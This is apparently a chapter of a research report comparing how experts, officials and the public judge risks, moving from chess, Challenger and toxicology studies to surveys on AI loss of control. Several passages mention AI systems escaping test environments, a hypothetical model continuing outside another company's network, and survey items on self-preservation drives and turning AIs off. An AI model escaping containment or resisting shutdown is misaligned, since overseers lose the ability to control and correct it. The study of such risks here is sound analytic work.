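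Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence is that experts are inflexible. Trinh, in *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise*, considers it abundant and cites studies in which experts adapted slowly to changed instructions or conditions. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, found the studies they reviewed sparse and unconvincing. In one, researchers changed the rules of bridge, and experts had more trouble than novices adapting to the deeper changes but still played better. Bilalić and colleagues also argue that bridge with new rules is a new game, in which nobody is yet an expert.

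Bilalić and colleagues designed a fairer test, using chess problems that had both a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. Once players had found the familiar solution, many did not see the better one. Bilalić and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Pertti Saariluoma that found a large effect, though each group had only six players. When a familiar solution was available, players chose the best one only 11% of the time. When Saariluoma moved one piece so that the familiar solution no longer worked, a similar group found the best one 69% of the time.

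In the experiments by Bilalić and colleagues, the familiar solution reduced experts' performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker, a very large drop. But stronger players were less affected, which is good evidence against the idea that people become steadily more rigid as they learn more.

The same researchers later tracked players' eye movements. *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) explains that players kept looking at the parts of the board relevant to their first idea, even when they believed they were searching for alternatives. An expert in this position may sincerely report having looked for another explanation and found none.

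Investigators of an AI incident could make this mistake if they found an ordinary explanation first. Suppose a model entered another company's network during a badly configured test. Security staff often see bad configurations, and this one may explain how the model got out but not why it carried on once it was outside. Great skill partly protected the chess players, but whether it would protect the investigators depends on whether the incident falls within their field. For someone who has spent twenty years fixing software faults, an agent that deliberately hides its actions may fall outside that field, much as bridge with new rules did for expert bridge players.

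### Whether outsiders would do better

These mistakes are a reason to prefer non-technical judges only if those judges make fewer of them, and the available comparisons mostly suggest that they make more. The students were worse than the mechanics at noticing missing branches. In laboratory experiments with many kinds of people, between 20% and 50% of true values fell outside the 98% ranges that participants gave, compared with a median of 14% in the smaller sets of physics measurements. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the results give no sign that lay people are better at setting such ranges. In another study that Slovic and colleagues describe, lay people judged which of two causes of death was more common, and they were right only 90% of the time when they put their odds of being right at a million to one or more.

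Engineers at NASA were also less complacent than their managers. Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. NASA officials answered that the shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman questioned whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

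The engineers and the managers both underestimated the risk. NASA's safety office later estimated it at 1 in 10 for the 16 flights up to and including Challenger's last, according to collectSPACE, a space history website. The engineers' figure was therefore about ten times too low, which supports the critics of expertise, but the managers' figure was about ten thousand times too low.

The booster engineers also raised the alarm before the Challenger launch. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Allan McDonald of Morton Thiokol, the boosters' manufacturer, recalls hearing that the temperature might fall to 18°F (about −8°C) overnight and worrying that the O-rings would not work properly. Thiokol and NASA held an emergency teleconference that night. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the engineers did not have enough data to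 persuade NASA's managers that it was unsafe to fly. The managers wanted proof of danger before they would stop the launch, when they could have required proof that it was safe. An AI company's board could make the same choice when its safety staff raise a concern they cannot yet prove.

The managers had a less technical role than the engineers, but they may not have had less technical training. Vaughan, who worked with NASA's leaders after the Columbia accident, describes them as trained in engineering. Engineers also disagreed among themselves about the chance of failure for the main engines alone. Those at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, put it at 1 in 10,000, and those at NASA's Marshall center put it at 1 in 300. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. They were all engineers judging the same engine, so something other than technical training,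 perhaps whom they worked for, must explain a gap of at least a hundredfold.

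## The view that values, employer and specialism matter more than training

People who hold the third view think disagreements like the one over the shuttle's engines are typical. They believe a person's employer, field and political values are better predictors of how that person will judge a risk than technical training is. If so, a safety researcher and a product engineer at the same AI laboratory might disagree more than the engineer and the company's lawyer do, and an oversight body could hire many technical people without getting a range of views.

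Much of the evidence concerns chemicals and nuclear waste. Two recent surveys cover AI experts, but neither compares technical officials with non-technical ones.

### Employer and field

Toxicologists often test whether a chemical causes cancer by giving it to animals, and then have to judge how far the result applies to people. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic's *Intuitive Toxicology* describes a survey, first published in 1992, of 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology. Toxicologists in industry thought chemicals were less harmful than those in universities and government did. This is an affiliation effect, the tendency of equally trained experts to judge a risk differently depending on who employs them.

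In the survey for *Intuitive Toxicology II*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues asked whether evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably certain that the chemical will cause cancer in people. Only 22% of industry toxicologists agreed, compared with 48.9% of academics and 52.7% of government employees. Yet industry toxicologists were somewhat more confident than the others that animal tests in general predict effects on people. They became less confident only when a test had found cancer. That looks like bias in favour of their employers' products, but there are other possible explanations.

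Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated the survey in Canada in 1993, and 150 of the 490 members of the Canadian Society of Toxicology replied. Of the industry toxicologists, 42.1% agreed with the statement about cancer, against 58.3% of academics and 56.4% of government employees. The three groups gave almost identical answers on the general reliability of animal tests. Each group had only 37 to 60 people, so the Canadian gap alone could be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as the larger American gap.

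Employers also give people different experience. The Canadian academics did more research and worked more with animals, while the industry toxicologists knew more about product testing and had worked more with human subjects. Someone who had often seen a chemical harm rats but not people would have a good reason to doubt animal results, whoever employed them. People may also choose employers whose outlook they already share. A one-time survey cannot separate these explanations, but surveying people before and after they change jobs might.

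If working at an AI laboratory makes people worry less, an engineer who moves to a regulator should gradually start to worry more. If laboratories instead attract people who already worry less, the engineer will bring that outlook along, and rules about conflicts of interest will not remove it.

A person's field also matters. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about environmental risks, particularly nuclear waste. Life scientists saw greater risks from nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They also strongly opposed imposing risks on people who had not consented. Whatever their field, scientists at universities or in state and local government saw more risk than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private research laboratories.

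These differences were statistically significant, but small differences can be statistically significant in a sample of about a thousand people. A scientist's field is also a form of training, since biologists know more about what radiation does to cells and engineers know more about how to contain it. The survey is therefore better evidence against treating all scientists as one group than against the idea that knowledge affects judgment.

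### Political values and scientific knowledge

People with different political values often disagree about risks, and learning more science does not necessarily reduce the disagreement. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (2012), Dan Kahan and colleagues reported a survey of 1,540 American adults. They tested people's scientific knowledge and skill with numbers, and asked about their values. Higher scores went with slightly more worry about climate change among people who favoured equality and community, but with less worry among people who favoured social hierarchy and individual freedom.

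Kahan explains this by cultural cognition, a theory that people adopt beliefs about risk that fit their group's values. On this account, people who reason well are better at defending whatever their group believes. The survey doesn't prove the theory, because knowledgeable people on each side may have read more from sources they trusted and reached different conclusions in good faith. In a later experiment, Kahan asked people to interpret figures about gun control, and the more numerate participants seemed more divided along party lines. When Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, they found little evidence that numeracy had this effect.

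Kahan studied the public, but the Canadian survey allows a similar test on experts. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues averaged each toxicologist's ratings of 38 hazards, which ranged from nuclear power to street drugs. Toxicologists who saw more risk overall tended to want people to be treated more equally and to think that people in authority abuse their power. They also tended to oppose exposing people to very small risks without their consent. The public saw much more risk than the toxicologists did, but values were related to perceived risk in much the same way in both groups. Across the 26 statements that both groups answered, the two sets of correlations between opinions and perceived risk correlated at 0.84.

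To test whether values affect professional judgements as well as general ratings of hazards, the researchers gave the toxicologists the results of four real animal studies of an unnamed chemical. They asked how strong the evidence was in each study that the chemical caused cancer. A US government panel had already assessed the same studies. Only eight toxicologists, or 5.7%, agreed with the majority of the panel on all four. Those who saw stronger evidence of cancer were more likely to be women and to think that nuclear power stations put society at high risk, a belief that is irrelevant to whether a chemical causes cancer in rats.

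These two characteristics and two others had a combined correlation of 0.40 with the toxicologists' readings of the evidence, so they account for about 16% of the variation. The researchers found them by searching through dozens of possible predictors, so some may have correlated by chance. One of the four was also inconsistent, because toxicologists who trusted people in authority saw more evidence of cancer in this task but less risk in the rest of the survey. The task is convincing evidence that equally qualified experts can read the same data differently, but weak evidence that values are the reason.

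In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, Slovic argues that scientists' worldviews and values influence them most when they are working at the limits of their expertise. If so, worldviews and values should especially influence judgments about permanent loss of control of AI, because nobody has seen it happen.

### Whether officials reason like the public

The third view also implies that holding office does not by itself change how people reason. Political scientists have tested this by running the same experiment on officials and on members of the public. In 2022 Joshua Kertzer combined 162 comparisons from such experiments. The officials included current and former politicians, civil servants and military officers. Each experiment randomly assigned people different versions of a question, and Kertzer checked whether the change affected officials and the public by different amounts.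 After correcting for the number of comparisons, he found a difference in only 19 of them, about 12%.

Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, checked this result by removing 23 comparisons they considered unsuitable, such as placebo tests, and pooling similar ones. The share of comparisons that showed a difference rose to 23%, so officials and the public still responded alike in most cases. But they also noticed that few of the experiments had clearly affected anyone. Only 28 changes had a statistically significant effect on the public, and only 30 on officials. If a change affects nobody, officials and the public will appear to respond in the same way.

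Where officials clearly responded, their response differed from the public's in 19 of 30 cases. This figure probably exaggerates the difference, because small samples of officials sometimes show large effects by chance, and selecting for large effects picks up some of these flukes. The 30 cases still make Kertzer's average weaker evidence of similarity than it first appears, but they don't establish a general difference.

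Officials may also make some mistakes more often than other people. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. In one, a government had invested $500 million in small-business loans and got back less than expected. Its officials wanted another $100 million, which they said would recover the shortfall and pay for itself. According to the article's *Supporting Materials*, 84% of politicians would have approved the money, compared with 71% of citizens.

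Sheffer and colleagues attribute this to the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people continue with something because they have already invested in it. But politicians who were told the shortfall was $200 million were no more willing to continue than those who were told it was $50 million. Approving the money would also have been sensible for anyone who believed the officials' forecast, and politicians may have believed it more often than citizens did.

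The researchers also asked politicians and citizens to choose between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble in a hypothetical public health crisis. The share of politicians choosing the gamble rose from 41% when the outcomes were presented as gains to 80% when the same outcomes were presented as losses. Citizens shifted by a similar amount, from 36% to 71%. In Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (2018), Sheffer and Loewen call their results surprising, since politicians have expert advisers and regularly review government programmes. If officials are as sensitive to wording when they decide about AI, whoever writes their briefing could influence whether they shut a system down.

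People's motives can also matter more than whether they hold office. The political scientist Curtis Bram ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, and found the three groups similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. The most willing included committed ideologues and politicians in highly competitive districts. None of the experiments separated officials by technical training, so they cannot show whether it would have helped.

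### Two outlooks among AI experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate-level training or professional experience in machine learning, so everyone in the sample was technical in that sense. Most were academics. They rated nine statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

Field found that people who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that humans could always turn them off and that others overstated the danger of catastrophe. Field calls this outlook "AI as controllable tool". People with the opposite outlook, "AI as uncontrollable agent", expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

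The average answers show how much specialism mattered:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

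Academics and industry staff gave similar answers, while safety researchers differed considerably from both on the first two statements. This supports the third view, but the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. Most came from the Cambridge fellowship programme in which Field carried out the research.

Many AI experts probably hold a mixture of the two outlooks. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

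Field also asked how well people knew certain terms. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Another was scalable oversight, meaning methods of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among those who knew that term well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

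Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who knew the idea were more worried on average, but the correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in their answers. The most worried people also knew slightly less about machine learning itself. A test of machine learning knowledge would therefore identify different people as experts than a test of AI safety knowledge would, and their opinions would differ.

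### Whether knowledge produces concern

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. But the correlation between familiarity and worry would look the same if people who were already worried sought out the research. Safety researchers alone could also account for much of the correlation, because their work requires them to know the terms used in safety research and attracts people who are worried. Finding a correlation among the academics alone would help rule out this second explanation.

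In a more direct test, survey participants read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and rated the nine statements again. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention human extinction. Participants became slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

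This result gives little support to the claim that knowledge produces concern, but it doesn't refute it. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The reading also took less than five minutes, while someone who knows a field well has usually spent months on it. A better experiment would randomly assign engineers to a full course on AI safety or an equally long course on another subject, then ask for their views a year later.

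If learning about loss of control makes people more concerned, sceptical engineers on an oversight body's staff will tend to become more worried after taking a course on it. If people instead read the literature because they are already concerned, those engineers will learn new terms from the course but mostly keep their opinions.

### How far AI experts disagree

A larger survey shows how little AI experts agree about what to worry about most. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The panel included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how others answered and why, and can then revise their answers.

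Each expert chose three of 24 kinds of risk as their greatest concerns for the next five years. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5% of the lists, so even the most common choice appeared only about twice as often as it would have by chance.

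Some of this spread comes from the list of options. Several categories overlap, so two experts with the same fear of an AI system escaping control could have put it under "dangerous capabilities" or under "misalignment". But Saeri and colleagues also found sharp disagreement about the probability of catastrophe, which they defined as an outcome such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Experts disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as misalignment, than about familiar ones such as cybercrime. They still disagreed after two rounds of reading other people's reasons.

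The experts agreed more about who should act than about how likely a disaster is. For most of the risks, they gave the greatest responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. Saeri and colleagues report the panel's answers as a whole, so their study doesn't show whether the technical members disagreed with the policy advisers or mainly with one another.

Eminent researchers are just as divided. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said at the same event that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligent system under control. Forbes Australia reported both warnings in *"Sock puppets"* (2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, put the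 chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI below 1%. Field contrasts this with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99%.

LeCun gave that figure in 2023 and Yampolskiy gave his in 2024, so neither reflects the incidents of 2026. Christiano was also estimating the chance of a takeover within a fixed period, rather than of an existential catastrophe at any time. But these differences in dates and definitions can't plausibly explain the gap between 1% and 99%. All four are highly qualified computer scientists, so a government could get almost any estimate it wanted through its choice of technical adviser.

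### Differences between group averages

Technical and non-technical people could still differ on average despite this disagreement. Height varies greatly among both men and women, but men are still taller on average. A fairly small difference between averages can have a large effect on a committee.

Suppose the electricity company lets a committee of nine decide whether to suspend its repair agent. Engineers vary widely in how dangerous they think the agent is, and so do administrators, but the average administrator's estimate is half a standard deviation higher. (The standard deviation measures how much people within a group vary.) If each group's estimates follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen administrator will be more worried than a randomly chosen engineer only 64% of the time. If half of the engineers are worried enough to vote for suspension, and administrators vote for it at the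 same level of concern, 69% of administrators will do so. If members vote independently and the majority decides, a committee of nine engineers will suspend the agent 50% of the time, and a committee of nine administrators about 89%.

Gaps between experts and the public can be real, as they are in toxicology. When the Canadian researchers asked whether a chemical that causes cancer in animals will cause it in people, 82.3% of the public agreed, compared with 51.3% of toxicologists. This 31-point gap is about twice the one between industry and academic toxicologists. The public was also more likely to call a hazard a "high risk" in 36 of 38 cases. Toxicologists clearly differed by employer and values, but those differences were much smaller than the difference between toxicologists and the public.

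Kertzer found that foreign policy leaders and the American public rank issues similarly, but the size of their ratings could still differ. He compared the opinions of 5,741 leaders with those of 20,479 members of the public, in surveys from 1975 to 2018. After he adjusted for demographic differences, the two groups' answers correlated at between 0.76 and 0.90, depending on the year. The correlation would be perfect even if leaders rated every threat ten points lower than the public did.

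Adjusting for demographics does not always close the gap, either. Weakliem (2023) found that leaders have long rated controlling illegal immigration as less important than the public does, and that demographic differences explain only a small part of this. Leaders in the same survey also disagreed along party lines.

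## How AI researchers and the public differ on loss of control

AI experts see less risk in AI than the public does, much as toxicologists see less risk in chemicals. On loss of control, the two groups disagree most clearly about how likely it is. There is much less evidence that they disagree about how bad it would be, or about whether governments should regulate AI. The surveys compare AI experts with ordinary adults, and hardly anyone in either group makes policy.

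### Ratings of 71 scenarios

The most detailed comparison is *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal AI & Society in 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*. The researchers, from RWTH Aachen University in Germany, used the psychometric approach. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as creating many jobs or coming to see humans as a threat. They asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 German adults to each rate 15 randomly chosen statements on how likely, how risky, how beneficial, and how good or bad overall each one was. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

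On average, experts rated the scenarios as less risky than the public did (19.3 against 34.7), more likely (25.2 against 12.7) and more beneficial (15.3 against −5.2). Brauner and colleagues call the differences small. Their test statistics imply that the gap in perceived risk was about half a standard deviation of people's average ratings. A gap of that size made a large difference to the electricity company's committee.

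These averages reveal little about loss of control, because most of the scenarios concern work, medicine and daily life. A person's general worry about AI is also an imperfect guide to their worry about catastrophe. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* found that answers about AI's existential risks and its immediate risks formed two separate clusters.

### Likelihood and severity

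The ratings of individual scenarios are more useful. In each cell of this table, the experts' average comes first and the public's second.

| Within ten years | Likelihood | Risk | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can no longer control AI | −24.2 / 18.1 | 43.9 / 57.2 | −50.8 / −45.8 |
| AI destroys humanity | −76.0 / −19.8 | 30.7 / 42.3 | −80.8 / −43.4 |
| AI considers humans a threat | −46.7 / −11.6 | 23.3 / 39.3 | −78.3 / −42.8 |
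| AI can recreate itself | 12.0 / 21.2 | 60.0 / 51.8 | −30.7 / −33.9 |
| AI makes independent decisions that affect our lives | 56.9 / 33.6 | 50.0 / 52.8 | −5.6 / −28.7 |
| Criminals misuse AI | 90.5 / 67.7 | 77.8 / 68.4 | −92.1 / −66.1 |

The public thought it more likely than not that people would lose control of AI within ten years, while the experts thought it less likely than not. The two groups differed by 42 points on this question and by 56 points on whether AI would destroy humanity. Yet the experts were more confident than the public that AI would make independent decisions affecting people's lives. They seem to expect people to hand many decisions to AI while keeping the ability to take them back.

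Each person rated only 15 statements, so about 25 experts rated each statement. In a group that small, chance could easily move an average by 10 or 15 points. The gaps in likelihood are too large to be explained by chance, but chance could explain the 13-point gap in the perceived risk of losing control.

Experts and the public gave loss of control almost the same overall value, but the experts were much more negative about AI destroying humanity. In Brauner and colleagues' table, the experts are also more negative about AI dividing society and seeing humans as a threat, although in the paper's text the public is described as more negative about all three.

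The public's ratings of value are hard to take literally. On average, people rated the destruction of humanity as less bad than criminal misuse of AI or AI supervising their private lives (−50.6), which few people can really believe. Some may have rated extinction mildly because they thought it would never happen, and others may have answered carelessly. The ratings therefore can't show that experts care more about extinction than the public does, but they give no reason to think that experts care less.

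The statement about losing control is also vague. It could describe a single system that its owner cannot switch off, or the permanent, global loss of control that Stix and colleagues call Strict. If the public pictured the first and the experts pictured the second, the two groups could give very different likelihoods without disagreeing. A survey that described one specific failure would help show how much of the gap reflects real disagreement.

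### How much risk counts against AI

Brauner and colleagues also asked how people combine risks and benefits into an overall opinion. They used regression, which estimates how much one rating changes with another while holding the rest constant. If the scale runs from −1 to +1, a person's average overall rating of AI is roughly:

- Experts: −0.101 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit
- Public: −0.036 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

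Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts discount AI's risks more heavily than the public does. If two experts see the same benefits in AI but one rates its risks 0.6 higher, that expert will rate AI about 0.12 lower overall. For two members of the public who differ in the same way, the gap will be about 0.22.

The conclusion depends on comparing people rather than scenarios. When Brauner and colleagues compared the 71 scenarios instead, the weight on risk was −0.483 for experts and −0.504 for the public. With these weights, experts rate a scenario that seems 0.6 riskier about 0.29 lower overall, and the public rates it about 0.30 lower. Benefits counted slightly more for the experts (0.795 against 0.710), but that difference could be due to chance.

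The first analysis measures whether people who find AI risky in general also dislike it in general, and the second measures whether people dislike the riskier uses of AI more than the safer ones. A regulator deciding whether to allow a particular system makes a judgment more like those in the second analysis, where experts and the public gave risk almost the same weight.

One possible reason for the difference is that members of the public who dislike AI rate it badly on every scale, while experts who like AI may still think it dangerous. Among the public, people who saw more risk tended to see less benefit (a correlation of −0.64), but the link was much weaker among the experts (−0.30). Luye Bao and colleagues found a similar pattern in a survey of 2,352 AI scientists. They classed 40.9% of the scientists as ambivalent, meaning that those scientists saw both high risks and high benefits,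 compared with 21.2% of the public.

### American experts and the American public

The best-known comparison is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts living in the US between August and October 2024. It recruited the experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. They included people who work on AI's business applications, social impacts and ethics, so not all were technical.

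Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Among the public, 51% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts.

The gap was much smaller on several specific dangers. In Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions, and experts were slightly more worried than the public about inaccurate information (70% against 66%). The public was much more worried about job losses (56% against 25%). Pew did not include loss of control among these concerns. 55% of the public and 57% of experts wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, but that is different from being able to stop a system that misbehaves.

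Majorities of both groups, about six in ten adults and 56% of experts, also worried more that government regulation of AI would be too weak than too strict. Someone who thinks a disaster is unlikely can still want rules to prevent one, or want rules for other reasons, such as bias and privacy.

Pew's results give the third view mixed support. Among experts, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The figures for experts overall and the public were close (55% and 59%), so an expert's employer mattered much more than expertise did. But on AI's effect on the country, the 39-point gap between experts and the public was larger than even the 27-point gap between male and female experts.

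Gender explains only a little of the gap between Pew's experts and the public. The experts were mostly men, and men are more positive about AI than women. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. With equal numbers of men and women, the experts' figure would have been about 50%, still far above the public's 17%.

### What an open question leaves out

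For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Researchers could name any topic, whereas participants in the studies by Pew and by Brauner and colleagues rated topics chosen for them.

The researchers' 3,718 answers fell into 51 categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Only 4.0% of answers concerned alignment and control, and 3.4% concerned existential risk. The public's poor understanding of AI came up more often (5.4%) than either.

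These two figures understate concern about loss of control, because the team put related answers into three other categories: advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). An answer could belong to up to three categories, so the combined share for all five is between 4% and 12%. It is probably near 12%, because other categories overlapped little. For example, the four categories for harmful or careless use of AI add up to 26.8% and covered nearly 25% of answers. Even 12% is a minority, but it is similar to the share for malicious use.

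O'Donovan and colleagues also gave researchers a list of possible harms from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public. Researchers and the public chose the same top three: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They differed much more on whether the risks of AI outweigh the benefits. Only 9% of researchers thought so, compared with 28% of the public.

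In a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% of AI researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. The survey did not define the term, which usually means AI that can do most things people can. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence, which goes further than these answers allow. About 5% of the researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not.

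A survey that asks only for people's greatest worry doesn't measure their other worries. Suppose every AI researcher thinks that AI will certainly spread misinformation and that it has a 5% chance of causing human extinction. If a survey asks for their greatest worry, they may all name misinformation and none will name extinction. If another survey asks for the probability of extinction, they will all answer 5%. News reports on the two surveys could seem to conflict even if both were accurate.

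Real surveys similarly find that few researchers raise loss of control unprompted as their main worry, but many treat it as a serious possibility when asked. Most of the AI experts in Field's much smaller sample thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts in the German study thought loss of control within ten years unlikely, but their average answer was close to the mildest of the three "unlikely" options.

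O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all. They criticise a 2023 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers for the chance of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In their view, this treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides their uncertainty. The objection is reasonable, since there is no record to learn from. But someone deciding whether to suspend a system needs some estimate of how likely the harm is, which a list of greatest worries does not provide.

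The answers a survey offers also matter. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports that surveys of the American public consistently find more concern than excitement, but that a substantial proportion of people say they feel both equally when given that option. In Pew's surveys, 38% of experts and 38% of the public chose it. Without it, these people would have had to choose between concern and excitement, and the gap between experts and the public might have been different.

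### Knowledge of AI and willingness to use it

Among the general public, knowing more about AI does not consistently go with being more comfortable with it, although experts' optimism might suggest that it would. Tully and colleagues found in 2025 that people with lower AI literacy were more willing to use AI. Brauner and colleagues cite one study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT thought AI riskier, and another in which people with greater technological competence trusted AI more.

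These findings are compatible, because people can use a chatbot every day and still think AI is dangerous or doubt that it will benefit the country. AI experts also chose to work on AI, so their optimism may have come before their knowledge. Horowitz and Kahn found that reliance on AI peaked among people with some knowledge of it, which is another reason not to expect attitudes toward AI to change steadily with expertise.

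Knowledge may have more effect on which failures people notice. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 Americans scenarios about fictional AI systems, most often a chatbot called Waso. Each scenario illustrated one or more ways generative AI can fail. Participants readily recognised failures that appear in a system's output, such as invented facts, but often missed those that begin earlier, when developers collect data, design a system or decide to release it.

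Anthropic's incidents were partly failures of this less visible kind, because they arose from a misunderstanding with a contractor. An official who knows AI mainly as a user might ask why the model misbehaved but not how the company had arranged the test. This is only a plausible extension of Li and colleagues' result, since they did not study officials or loss of control. An official who has investigated industrial accidents might ask about the arrangements anyway.

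### Who answered, and when

None of these expert samples represents AI experts in general. Brauner and colleagues recruited theirs partly through professional contacts and asked them to pass the survey on. Of the 119 experts, 77 were from Germany and 11 claimed only basic knowledge of AI. The experts answered in English and the public in German, so translation may explain some of the differences on individual statements.

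O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published papers and report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number who started the survey. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. The low response would have to distort the results greatly to change the overall finding. Even if researchers who did not take part were twice as likely to name existential risk as their greatest worry, the share among all those invited would still be below 7%. But the survey was only in English, and only 8% of those who gave a country worked in China, so it may miss differences between countries.

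Pew weighted its public sample to match the US population but could not do the same for the experts, because nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession. In the public survey, 91% of the panel members Pew approached took part, but Pew Research Center's *Methodology* reports a cumulative response rate of 3%, which also counts people who declined to join the panel or later left it. Pew also received too few answers from experts in government to report them separately, although theirs are the expert opinions that would be most relevant to an oversight body.

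Results from one country may not apply to another. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a nine-country survey in which 50% of Americans thought AI was already harming society, compared with 35% of people in continental Europe. A German expert and an American legislator might therefore disagree for reasons unrelated to technical training.

The survey answers are also old for such a fast-moving subject. Pew and University College London did their surveys in 2024, and Brauner and colleagues had finished theirs by August 2025. *When experts and the public see AI differently* (Rossi, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Stanford University's annual AI Index was still using Pew's 2024 figures to describe the gap. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* reports that public opinion of AI scientists hardly changed between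 2024 and 2025, and that in both years people rated the scientists lowest on unintended consequences.

These findings predate the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke out of their test environments. The public already thought loss of control more likely than not, so the incidents may have changed the experts' estimates more. If so, the gap between the two groups' estimates could have narrowed even if the public's stayed the same.

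## What officials expect and how much risk they accept

Hardly anyone in those surveys had ever held public office. The best evidence on people who have comes from Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Some 87% worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and senior diplomats.

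Of the respondents, 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 55% named technology or technology policy as an area of expertise. The technology category combines people who write rules for AI with people who test it, so it doesn't show how many respondents were technical.

### The chance of losing control

The median respondent put the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years at 33%. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and 87% of respondents said 10% or more. In Mauro (2026), *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Tkeshelashvili describes respondents as "very confident" that this will happen. The figures don't support that description, because half of the respondents thought AI was at least twice as likely to stay under human control as not.

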